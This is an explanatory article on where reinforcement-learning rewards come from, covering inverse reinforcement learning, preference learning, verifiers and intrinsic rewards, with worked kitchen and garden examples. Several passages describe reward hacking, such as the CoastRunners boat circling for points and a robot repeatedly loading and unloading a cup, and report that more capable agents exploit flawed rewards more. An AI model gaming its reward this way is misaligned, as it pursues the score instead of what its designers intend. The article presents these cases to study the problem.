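# Learning Rewards from Human Demonstrations or from an Agent's Own Signals

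## What a reward function is and where it can come from

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each situation or action. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to know the right action in advance. For example, a person who plays chess badly can still reward an agent for winning.

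Most of what people want from machines comes with no ready-made score, so something has to produce one. Engineers can write a scoring rule by hand, infer one from watching people do the task, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), or fit one to people's judgements of the agent's behaviour. They can also use a measurement of the world as the score, or have the agent compute a reward from its own observations, predictions or outputs, which is called intrinsic motivation. Most of these ideas are older than large language models, and developers now use versions of them to train such models.

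### A robot in a kitchen

For example, a household robot might move dirty cups from the table to the dishwasher. At each time step the robot is in some state, which consists of its position, the locations of the cups and its battery charge. It picks an action, such as driving forward, closing its gripper or going to recharge. The world then moves to a new state and the robot receives a reward, say 1 for each cup that reaches the dishwasher and −5 for each cup that breaks. Training changes the robot's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions.

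A good policy does not simply grab the largest reward on offer at the next step. It aims at the total over time, which researchers usually write as the discounted return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the reward at the next step, R₂ is the reward at the step after that, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a cup that arrives at the third step adds 0.81 to the return, and one that arrives at the sixth adds about 0.59.

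Suppose two cups are on the table. The robot can carry them one at a time, arriving at steps three and six, for a return of about 1.40. Or it can stack them and arrive with both at step four, but one time in fifty it drops the stack at that step and breaks both. Stacking has an expected return of about 1.28, so carrying them singly is better. Without the penalty for breakage, the expected return from stacking rises to about 1.43, and stacking becomes the best policy. Removing that one term from the reward function reverses which behaviour training favours, even though the kitchen, the robot and the owner's feelings about broken cups haven't changed.

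By convention, the reward counts as part of the agent's environment, even when the agent is a robot and a chip inside it computes the reward. This is because a robot that could set its reward to any value would have no task to learn.

The reward hypothesis claims that anything people mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to specify the requirements a goal must meet for this claim to hold, rather than to show that the claim is simply true or false. It is therefore an assumption that a given human goal can be expressed as a reward function, regardless of who writes the function.

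### A boat that circled for points

The standard example of a reward function gone wrong comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described training an agent to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players understand that the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, so they had included the game in an internal benchmark.

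The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire repeatedly, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than human players'.

The learning algorithm worked correctly, and the fault lay in the points. DeepMind (2020) analysed them as a shaping reward, which is extra reward given along the way to make a hard task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, a potential-based reward adds points when some measure of progress goes up and subtracts the same number when it goes back down, so a boat that returns to its starting point gains nothing overall. The targets in the lagoon added points on every lap and never subtracted any. Similarly, a kitchen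 robot that gets a point for each cup it loads, and loses none for taking a cup out, could keep collecting points by loading and unloading the same cup.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The lagoon problem is easy to fix once someone has seen it. Clark and Amodei worried about the general pattern, in which engineers cannot capture exactly what they want and use an imperfect substitute that is easy to measure. They suggested learning from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the race, or adding some human evaluation of the agent's runs. They also suggested inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games, but noted that this could go wrong. An agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might apply the same small penalty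 in a setting where leaving the road is dangerous.

### Five sources of reward, and what each asks of people

| Source of the reward | In the kitchen | What a person still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 1 per cup loaded, −5 per cup broken | The formula, with everything that matters in it |
| Inferred from demonstrations | A rule that would explain how the owner clears the table | Examples of the task done well, and an assumption about how the owner's goals produce the owner's actions |
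| Learned from human comparisons | A prediction of which of two video clips the owner would prefer | Judgements, often thousands of them |
| Measured in the environment | The number of clean cups on the shelf by evening | The choice of what to measure, and a sensor or test to measure it |
| Computed by the agent | Points for opening a cupboard whose contents it failed to predict | A formula, and a training environment where following it leads somewhere useful |

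A demonstration is a record of a person or expert doing the task, or an expert's finished answer to it. The simplest way to use one is behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrated actions by supervised learning without inferring their purpose. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function that would explain the actions, and can then use it to train an agent.

Demonstrations and comparisons make different demands. A demonstrator has to be able to do the task, whereas a judge only has to recognise a good result, as Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, pointed out. They trained agents on nine Atari video games without giving them the games' own scores. An annotator watched pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and marked the one closer to the intended goal. A neural network then learned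 to assign a reward to each moment of play, under the assumption that

P(annotator prefers clip A to clip B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A. If clip A comes out one point ahead, the model expects the annotator to choose it about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these percentages fit the recorded choices, and the agent learns from the predictions.

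The largest labelling schedule in the experiment used 6,800 such labels, although in most runs they came from a program that used the true game score rather than from a human annotator. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that demand a lot of exploration, agents trained from comparisons alone made no progress. According to Ibarz and colleagues, failures of this kind occur because an agent exploring more or less at random produces clips too similar for anyone's preference between them to carry much information. Demonstrations helped by guiding the agent to places it would not have found otherwise.

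A grounded reward is based on a measured consequence in the environment. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton are its best-known advocates. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they expect a new generation of agents to gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* lists some of the signals they have in mind, including resting heart rate, carbon dioxide levels and test results. Human feedback can also be grounded when it reports a consequence, such as how a cake tastes.

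In language-model training, the reward signal often comes from a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Test suites do this for code and proof checkers do it for mathematics. Automatic scoring can still depend on human input. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that a program can mark a mathematics answer instantly, but if it relies on a stored solution, every new problem needs a new solution. Game rules and proof checkers are more reusable, since the same rules can be used to score any number of attempts. But people may still have written the rules or the tests, and a proof checker can accept a proof of a formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem.

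Rewards that the agent computes itself require no one to demonstrate, judge or measure anything while training runs, but people still choose the formula and build or pick the environment where the agent trains. A robot rewarded for surprises will learn more in a furnished kitchen than in an empty room. A language model's training similarly depends on a set of questions and on the pretrained model itself, which has already learned from a great deal of human writing. These rewards also do not fully fit the convention that reward lies beyond the agent's control. The designer fixes the formula, but it uses the agent's own predictions or outputs, which change during training.

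### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own observations, predictions or outputs, with no human judgement or outside check of the task. Two research communities use the term for rewards that encourage nearly opposite things.

In classic reinforcement learning, intrinsic rewards mostly encourage an agent to seek novelty or control. The agent may receive reward when it wrongly predicts its next observation or reaches a state it has seldom visited. A robot with such rewards would tend to open cupboards it has not opened before. Other formulas reward the agent for having actions available that affect what happens next, a quantity called empowerment.

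In recent work on language models, an "intrinsic" reward is often based on the model's confidence in its own answers. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced one such method, Intuitor. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picking one. Intuitor measures how far those probabilities are from being equal and averages this over the answer to get a score called self-certainty. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the ones with higher self-certainty more likely.

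Suppose the vocabulary has only two words. If the model gives each a probability of 0.5, its self-certainty is 0. If it gives one word 0.9 and the other 0.1, its self-certainty is about 0.51, whichever word is right. Because the formula does not take correctness into account, the method relies on the assumption that the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) notes that exploration methods mostly raise entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, while confidence rewards lower it. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that rewarding confidence and rewarding novelty can push a model in opposite directions, the first towards answers it already favours and the second towards unfamiliar ones. Surveys nevertheless group the two together. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), for example, covers both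 under intrinsic motivation, along with a hybrid called DACE that penalises high certainty on difficult problems and rewards it on easy ones.

Using the same word for curiosity and confidence rewards can mislead readers, because results about one are little or no evidence about the other. For example, a finding that curiosity helps a robot explore is no evidence that confidence helps a chatbot reason.

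### Being capable and wanting the right thing

People arguing about rewards often conflate two questions. One is whether a signal makes an agent capable, meaning good at bringing about results. The other is whether the trained agent pursues the results people want.

The CoastRunners agent shows how much the answers can differ. From the points, it learned very well how to hit each of three targets just as it reappeared, which takes skill, but it did not learn to finish a race. A reward can also match what the designer wants but be hard to learn from. For example, an owner might give the kitchen robot a reward of 1 when the whole kitchen is clean and 0 otherwise. That may be just what the owner wants, but a robot that starts by moving at random will almost never clean a kitchen by accident, so it may never receive the reward it is supposed to learn from.

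Making an agent more capable does not by itself align its goals with the designer's. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built four environments with deliberately flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability by changing model capacity, action precision and observation noise. More capable agents typically scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. Because the researchers introduced the flaws themselves, the result does not show how common such flaws are in practice. It does suggest that where a flaw exists, a more capable agent will often exploit it more.

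Separately, training methods differ in how much human input they use, and Yang and colleagues arrange them on a ladder by this measure. At the bottom, a person supplies an answer or judgement for every training example. Higher up, reusable evaluators apply people's criteria, then the model or the environment starts to supply the rewards, and then the training tasks too. At the top, policy, rewards and tasks all adapt together, and people contribute mainly intentions, safety constraints and independent oversight. Yang and colleagues state that a method's place on the ladder measures neither its capability nor its alignment, the fit between what an AI system pursues and what people intend.

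Whether self-generated rewards can replace objectives that people specify therefore depends on two questions. Can a signal that the agent computes itself, with little human input, make it capable? And will an agent trained on that signal pursue what people want, including in situations its training didn't cover?

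## How a reward is inferred from demonstrations

To infer a reward from demonstrations, an IRL method needs an assumption about how a person's goals produce their actions. This assumption is called the demonstrator model, and it varies a good deal among the main methods.

Suppose a gardener pushes a wheelbarrow from a shed to a compost heap, across a garden divided into square cells. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses 2 flower cells, while the long route takes 6 steps and crosses none. The gardener takes the long route 9 times in 10. Each step gives a reward of −1, and each flower cell crossed adds a further −w. Without discounting, the long route has a return of −6 and the short route has a return of −4 − 2w. The task is to infer w from the gardener's choices.

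### Rewards that make the observed policy optimal

Ng and Russell (2000) used the simplest demonstrator model in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assuming that the expert always acts optimally. Their basic method takes the expert's whole policy and the probabilities of where each action leads, and computes a reward for every state.

Let R be the list of rewards, one per state. Call the expert's action in every state a₁, and let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving between states under that action. Let Pₐ be the same table for another action a. If V lists the expert's expected return from each state, then V = R + γP₁V, because the return is the current reward plus the discounted return from the next state. Rearranging gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

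Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, derives the rest from the definition of an optimal policy. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, the expert's action leads to next states that are worth at least as much on average as those any other action leads to:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

The condition is linear in R, the only unknown, so a standard linear programming routine can search for rewards that satisfy it.

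Many different rewards can make the expert's behaviour optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell therefore added two preferences for choosing among them. They favoured rewards that made the expert's action much better than the next best one, with a cap on how large the rewards could be. They also penalised the total size of the rewards, which tends to leave most states with a reward of zero.

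If the gardener always took the long route, any w of at least 1 would satisfy the condition −6 ≥ −4 − 2w. Maximizing the gap between the two routes' total rewards raises w to whatever cap the programmer has set, while a heavy enough penalty on the size of w brings it back down to 1. But the real gardener takes both routes, one nine times as often as the other. Both can be optimal only if w is exactly 1, where they tie, and a gardener who was indifferent between them would have no reason to favor one so heavily.

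Ng and Russell also described a version for problems with too many states to list. It uses sampled demonstrations and builds the reward from a few chosen features. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe that algorithm as impractical but an important first step.

### Matching the expert's averages

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) aimed to find a policy that performs as well as the expert, rather than to recover the true reward. They assumed the expert tries, not always successfully, to maximise a reward of the form θ · φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of known features of the state, such as which lane a car is in or whether it has just hit something, and θ is an unknown list of weights.

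The useful quantity is a policy's feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that the policy runs up on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the policy's expected return is θ · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same expected return under any weights. This means a learner can match the expert's performance by matching the expert's feature expectations, without knowing θ.

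The inputs are the features, the demonstrations and a way to solve the reinforcement learning problem for any given reward. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Average the features over the demonstrations to estimate the expert's feature expectations, and compute those of some arbitrary starting policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
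3. If that margin is below a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, compute its feature expectations and return to step 2.

The output is a collection of policies. A person can inspect them and pick one, or a program can mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each run.

In the garden example, the features are the number of steps and the number of flower cells. The gardener averages 5.8 steps and 0.2 flower cells per trip. The algorithm starts with a policy that always takes the short route, which has 4 steps and 2 flower cells. Abbeel and Ng's simpler variant of step 2 of the algorithm subtracts this policy's averages from the gardener's to get the weights, which are +1.8 per step and −1.8 per flower cell. The long route is best under those weights. Taking the long route on 90% of trips and the short route on the other 10% gives averages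 of exactly 5.8 steps and 0.2 flower cells, so the algorithm stops after one round.

The learner now behaves just like the gardener. But the weights it used pay it for walking, when by assumption each step costs the gardener 1! Abbeel and Ng were explicit that their method need not recover the expert's reward, and that their guarantee covers only performance. If there are k features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the sizes of the true weights sum to at most 1, then it is enough to have m demonstrations, where

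m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

With that many demonstrations, the learner's expected return is at most ε below the expert's with probability at least 1 − δ, measured by the expert's own unknown reward. The formula does not depend on the number of states, which helps with large problems. With 2 features, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95 percent confidence, it gives about 1,750 demonstrations. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the extra shortfall is at most proportional to the largest error in that approximation.

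This is a worst-case figure, and the experiments needed far less. In a highway driving simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. After 30 rounds per style, the researchers picked a policy by inspection, and in every case it resembled the demonstration. The method does not test whether the demonstrator's goals are good. When the demonstrated style was to hit as many cars as possible, the algorithm gave collisions a positive weight, and the learned driver scored 0.133 on the collision feature, compared with 0.117 for the demonstrator.

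### Making better routes more likely

Matching averages still leaves a choice, because many different mixtures of routes can produce the same ones. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled it with the principle of maximum entropy: among all the probability distributions over routes that match the demonstrated averages, take the most spread-out one, since any other would build in preferences that the averages do not support. When actions have predictable results, this leads to a simple formula:

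P(route) = e^R(route) / Z

R(route) is the total reward along the route, and Z is the sum of e^R over all possible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. The formula for predicting which of two video clips an annotator will prefer has the same form, with clips in place of routes. The route formula describes a demonstrator who usually does the better thing and makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose a little.

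It also gives the gardener's problem a single answer. The long route is e^(−6) / e^(−4 − 2w) = e^(2w − 2) times as likely as the short one. Setting this ratio equal to 9 gives w = 1 + ln(9)/2, or about 2.10, so the gardener treats a flower cell as roughly as bad as two extra steps. The estimate depends on how often the gardener takes the short route, and taking the long route 99 times in 100 would give a w of about 3.30. It also depends on fixing the penalty for a step at 1, because one ratio cannot determine two penalties.

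With many features there is no such shortcut, and the algorithm adjusts the weights θ step by step to make the demonstrated routes as probable as possible. The direction of each adjustment is the gradient of the log-probability:

gradient = (average feature counts in the demonstrations) − (average feature counts the model expects)

At w = 1 the two routes score the same, so the model predicts an average of 1 flower cell per trip. The gardener averages 0.2, so the gradient raises the penalty for flowers. At w = 2 the model predicts about 0.24, which is still slightly too high, and at w = 2.10 its average matches the gardener's. When actions have predictable results, the search can't get stuck at a local maximum below the best one.

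A road network has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues computed the second average in two passes. The first works backwards from the end of the journey and adds up e^R over all the ways to continue from each junction, which gives the probability of each turn. The second works forwards from the start and uses those probabilities to compute the expected number of times a driver uses each road. When actions have random results, the formula is only an approximation, and it assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

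"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving. The map had over 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described a route by its types of road, speeds, lanes and turns. The model was given only the start and end of 7,403 trips kept out of training. Its most likely route overlapped with the driver's real one for about 79 percent of the distance on average, compared with 78 percent for the best competing inverse reinforcement learning model and 72 percent for the fastest route. The improvement was statistically significant, but simply predicting the fastest route achieved most of the same accuracy.

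### Using a classifier as the reward

These methods are slow on large problems because each time the reward changes, they have to solve a reinforcement learning or planning problem again to find the behaviour it implies. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, questioned whether this is necessary when the goal is only to imitate an expert. They proved that inferring a reward and then training on it amounts to finding a policy that visits states and takes actions about as often as the expert does. Their method, GAIL, looks for that policy directly.

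GAIL borrows its design from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. Its inputs are demonstrations and an environment to practise in, with no table of transition probabilities. The second network, called the discriminator, takes a state and an action and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that they came from the learner and not from the expert. Training repeats three steps:

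1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that D is higher on the learner's records and lower on the expert's.
3. Adjust the policy a little to reduce log D, so that its behaviour becomes harder to tell from the expert's.

In full, the discriminator is trying to maximise, and the policy to minimise, the quantity

E_learner[log D(s,a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

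where H(π) measures how random the policy is and λ sets how much that counts.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure run, using trained programs as the experts. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance, however few demonstrations it had. On the humanoid task it equalled the expert, while behavioural cloning never got past 60 percent of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a task called Reacher. GAIL also needs a lot of practice in the environment, about as much as it took to train the experts from the true reward.

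GAIL's output is a policy, and its discriminator is no use as a reward afterwards. Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the best the discriminator can do is to output 0.5 for everything. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward survives the contest. In their method, AIRL, D is high for the expert's behaviour (the reverse of GAIL) and has a fixed form:

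D = e^f / (e^f + π(a|s))

Here f is a learned function and π(a|s) is the probability that the learner's current policy assigns to action a in state s. The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s).

We can treat the gardener's choice of route as a single action and assume that f has already reached its ideal values, which are the logarithms of the expert's probabilities, ln 0.9 for the long route and ln 0.1 for the short one. A learner that still takes each route half the time gets a reward of about 0.59 for the long route and −1.61 for the short one, so it shifts towards the long one. Once it takes the long route nine times in ten, both rewards are 0 and D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL. But f still differs between the routes by ln 9, about 2.20, the same as the difference in return in the maximum-entropy fit.

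There is a further complication, because f mixes what the expert wants with how the training environment happens to work. Fu and colleagues therefore split it:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms in h have the potential-based form that leaves the best policy unchanged, so they can absorb the effects of the environment, and g is kept as the reward. If the true reward depends only on the state, actions have predictable results and the environment meets a technical condition, then g at the optimum equals the true reward plus a constant. AIRL imitated experts about as well as GAIL on standard tasks, but its main purpose is to learn a reward that still works when the environment changes. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, from October 2026, still describes the same training loop and warns that it can take a lot of computation.

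According to the same 2026 work, AIRL is also less sensitive to flawed demonstrations. Researchers have since adapted this kind of adversarial training to language models.

### Why not just copy the actions?

Behavioural cloning is much simpler than inferring a reward. It needs no practice in the environment and no reinforcement learning, and it may be enough if there are plenty of demonstrations and the task stays the same. The case for inferring a reward therefore depends on what the reward can be used for besides copying the demonstrations.

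One argument for inferring a reward is that it can be much shorter than a policy. A policy for the garden has to list an action for every cell, whereas the gardener's reward is two numbers, the penalty for a step and the penalty for a flower cell. Learning the reward should therefore take fewer demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a grid of 16,384 cells divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward. Their algorithm came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than a program that copied the expert's action in cells it had seen in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere. The test favoured their algorithm because they built the true reward from the same 64 regions that they gave the algorithm as features.

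A reward also applies in places where nobody has demonstrated anything. Suppose the gardener moves to a new garden, where avoiding a single flower cell takes 3 extra steps. With a penalty of 2.10 per flower cell, the best route cuts through, although the gardener nearly always went round in the old garden. Copying the old turns would give either no route or the wrong one. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that even a small change, such as actions becoming less reliable, can make a learned policy unusable while the reward function still applies. Small errors can also carry a copied policy into situations the expert never met, where it makes more errors. But a reward transfers only if the method has found the right one, and the weights that rewarded the learner for walking would do badly in a garden with a long way round.

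An agent that optimises an inferred reward can do better than the person it learned from. At w = 2.10, the short route has a cost of about 8.20 and the long route has a cost of 6. The gardener took the short route on one trip in ten, for an average cost of 6.22, so an agent that always takes the long route does better. Matching methods such as GAIL don't aim for this improvement, because they would reproduce the short trips too. It is an improvement only if the short trip was a lapse. If the gardener was in a hurry that day, the agent has learned to ignore something the gardener cared about.

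### Helicopters that flew better than their pilot

The best-known early evidence that a learner can surpass its demonstrator came from radio-controlled helicopters at Stanford. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) recorded a human pilot's flights and used them to learn how the helicopter responds to its controls. Their reward had 24 features, including position errors, speed errors and sudden changes in the controls, and they used Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to find each feature's weight.

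The algorithm kept producing weights that were unsafe to fly, so the researchers set them by hand using a similar approach. They raised or lowered the weights for the features on which the helicopter's flight differed most from the pilot's. The helicopter then flew "funnels", fast sideways circles with its tail pointing at the centre, for twelve circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 metres. Expert pilots could keep that up for one or two circuits at most.

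For harder manoeuvres, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, collected about ten demonstrations of each and usually kept the best five. Each demonstration was flawed in a different way, so they treated them as noisy, unevenly timed versions of the one flight the pilot intended, and inferred that flight. Simple averaging would have failed because the pilot reached each point at a different time in each attempt, and the average of several flights may be one that no helicopter can fly. They then chose a reward that penalised departures from the inferred flight.

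The helicopter followed its target more consistently than the pilot had, and the pilot agreed that it flew better than the demonstrations. In one manoeuvre, the tic-toc, the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum with its tail towards the ground. The team had repeatedly failed to fly this manoeuvre with targets they wrote by hand, but the target inferred from demonstrations worked on the first attempt.

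Neither project is a pure case of inverse reinforcement learning. In the first, people set the final weights, and in the second, engineers supplied the reward and used the demonstrations to obtain a flight path. Both projects are still good evidence that several imperfect demonstrations can convey a goal that none of them achieves. They also needed a lot of human help beyond the flying. For the 2010 flips, rolls and tic-tocs, the engineers specified that the helicopter should stay in one place.

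## What demonstrations leave undecided about the demonstrator's goals

More demonstrations make an inferred reward more precise, but several rewards may still explain the same behaviour equally well. If the model of the demonstrator is wrong, the method can assign high confidence to a reward the person does not have. Without any such model, a person's behaviour is compatible with every possible reward.

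### Different rewards, same behaviour

If a demonstrator always follows a best policy, a reward of zero everywhere fits anything they do, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell had to design their method to avoid this solution. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 also leaves the best policy unchanged, so the same demonstrations fit both sets of rewards.

Potential shaping is a less obvious change. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

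R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the extra terms along a path that starts at s₀ and continues through s₁, s₂ and so on:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount.

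In the gardener's case, we can give each flower cell a potential of 10 and every other cell 0. With w at 2.10 and no discounting, the step into the flowerbed has a reward of 6.90 instead of −3.10, and the step out has −11 instead of −1. The short route still totals −8.20. The new rewards predict exactly the same trips as the old ones, though someone reading them might think the gardener loves walking into flowerbeds and hates leaving them.

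Demonstrators who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about their rewards. Under the maximum-entropy formula, the all-zero reward predicts that the gardener takes each route half the time, and doubling all the rewards predicts the long route almost 99 times in 100. A gardener who takes the long route 9 times in 10 therefore rules out both. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no method can distinguish the original reward from the shaped one, because both generate data with exactly the same distribution. According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the only other ambiguity for such a demonstrator in a fixed environment concerns situations the demonstrator has no chance of reaching.

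The shaped reward is harmless as long as the garden stays the same. But suppose the owner builds a second compost heap inside the flowerbed. The shaped reward still gives the agent 10 points for entering the flowers, and if the trip ends at the new heap, no later step subtracts them.

### Watching the same person somewhere else

One remedy is to observe the same person in more than one environment. If c is the penalty for a step, the gardener's choices in the first garden show only that 2w − 2c = ln 9. Suppose that in a second garden, avoiding a single flower cell takes 3 extra steps, and the gardener cuts through the flowers on 71 percent of trips. This gives 3c − w = 0.90, and the only solution to the two equations is c = 1 and w = 2.10.

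*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, for demonstrators with this kind of noise, two suitable environments are typically enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for checking whether a particular set of environments is enough. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh proved that if the learner can choose the environments by setting where each action leads, a small, logarithmic number of experiments recovers the reward as fully as is theoretically possible.

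In practice, nobody can rebuild a person's surroundings at will. The results also assume that the person has the same goals everywhere and that the learner has the right demonstrator model. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the task, as long as one reward close to the true one explains their behaviour in every environment. It excludes demonstrators who never make mistakes, because its method relies on mistakes to identify the reward.

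### When the demonstrator model is wrong

The estimate of 2.10 depends on an assumption about how consistent the gardener is. If the programmer assumes the gardener's choices are twice as consistent, the probability of a route is proportional to e^(2R) instead of e^R. The same 9-to-1 ratio now requires 2(2w − 2) = ln 9, so w is 1 + ln(9)/4, or about 1.55. A 2-step detour around one flower cell is worthwhile at 2.10 but not at 1.55, so a robot trained on the new estimate would run over flowers that the gardener would rather go round. Both estimates fit the trips perfectly, so the programmer can't tell from the trips which one is right.

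The mistake matters here because the programmer has fixed the penalty for a step at 1. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that assuming the wrong level of randomness only rescales the reward. If the robot learns both penalties from both gardens, the doubled assumption gives 0.50 for a step and 1.05 for a flower cell. A flower cell is then still as bad as 2.10 steps, so the robot behaves properly.

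Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard demonstrator models can tolerate in general. They considered a learner with unlimited data that finds a reward under which its assumed model reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. They asked whether, when the assumed model is wrong, this reward still has the same best policies as the true reward, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

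| Assumed demonstrator | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | None; the ranking is ambiguous even without an error |
| Boltzmann-rational: the probability of an action grows exponentially with the best return available after it | Any, as long as the real demonstrator takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes | A wrong noise level only |
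| Maximum causal entropy: a version of the maximum-entropy model for environments with randomness | No simple description | A wrong noise level only |

The Boltzmann model is by far the safest of the three if the aim is only to find the best policy, but none is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong model of where actions lead. The discount rate is especially worrying because researchers usually choose it somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to work out afterwards which rate a person was using.

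These tests are strict, since a reward fails if it changes the best policy at all. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct policies. But for tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reports a 2023 proof that arbitrarily small errors in the demonstrator model can lead to almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward's parameters. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) expect that nobody will ever build an error-free demonstrator model, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

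People also depart from the standard models in systematic ways, and Steinhardt and Evans collected examples of the errors this causes in IRL. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a model that assumes they knew the opening hours infers that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, a model that doesn't account for forgetting infers that they like resetting them.

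They also simulated a person who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. One model assumed that the person chose optimally apart from random noise. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the paper, and even when the person finished the paper, the model's estimate of how much they cared was little higher than at the start. Another model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but switch to the $100 once they can have it immediately. That model never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

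Checking a model's predictions may not reveal that it has the wrong goal for the demonstrator. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts their actions correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the real goal could easily do worse if it gets a few details of the plan wrong.

A demonstrator's bias can help the learner infer their goals, though, if the learner knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards close to a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal the preference. An optimist reveals it by taking the risk and heading for the reward they like better.

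### Any reward fits any behaviour

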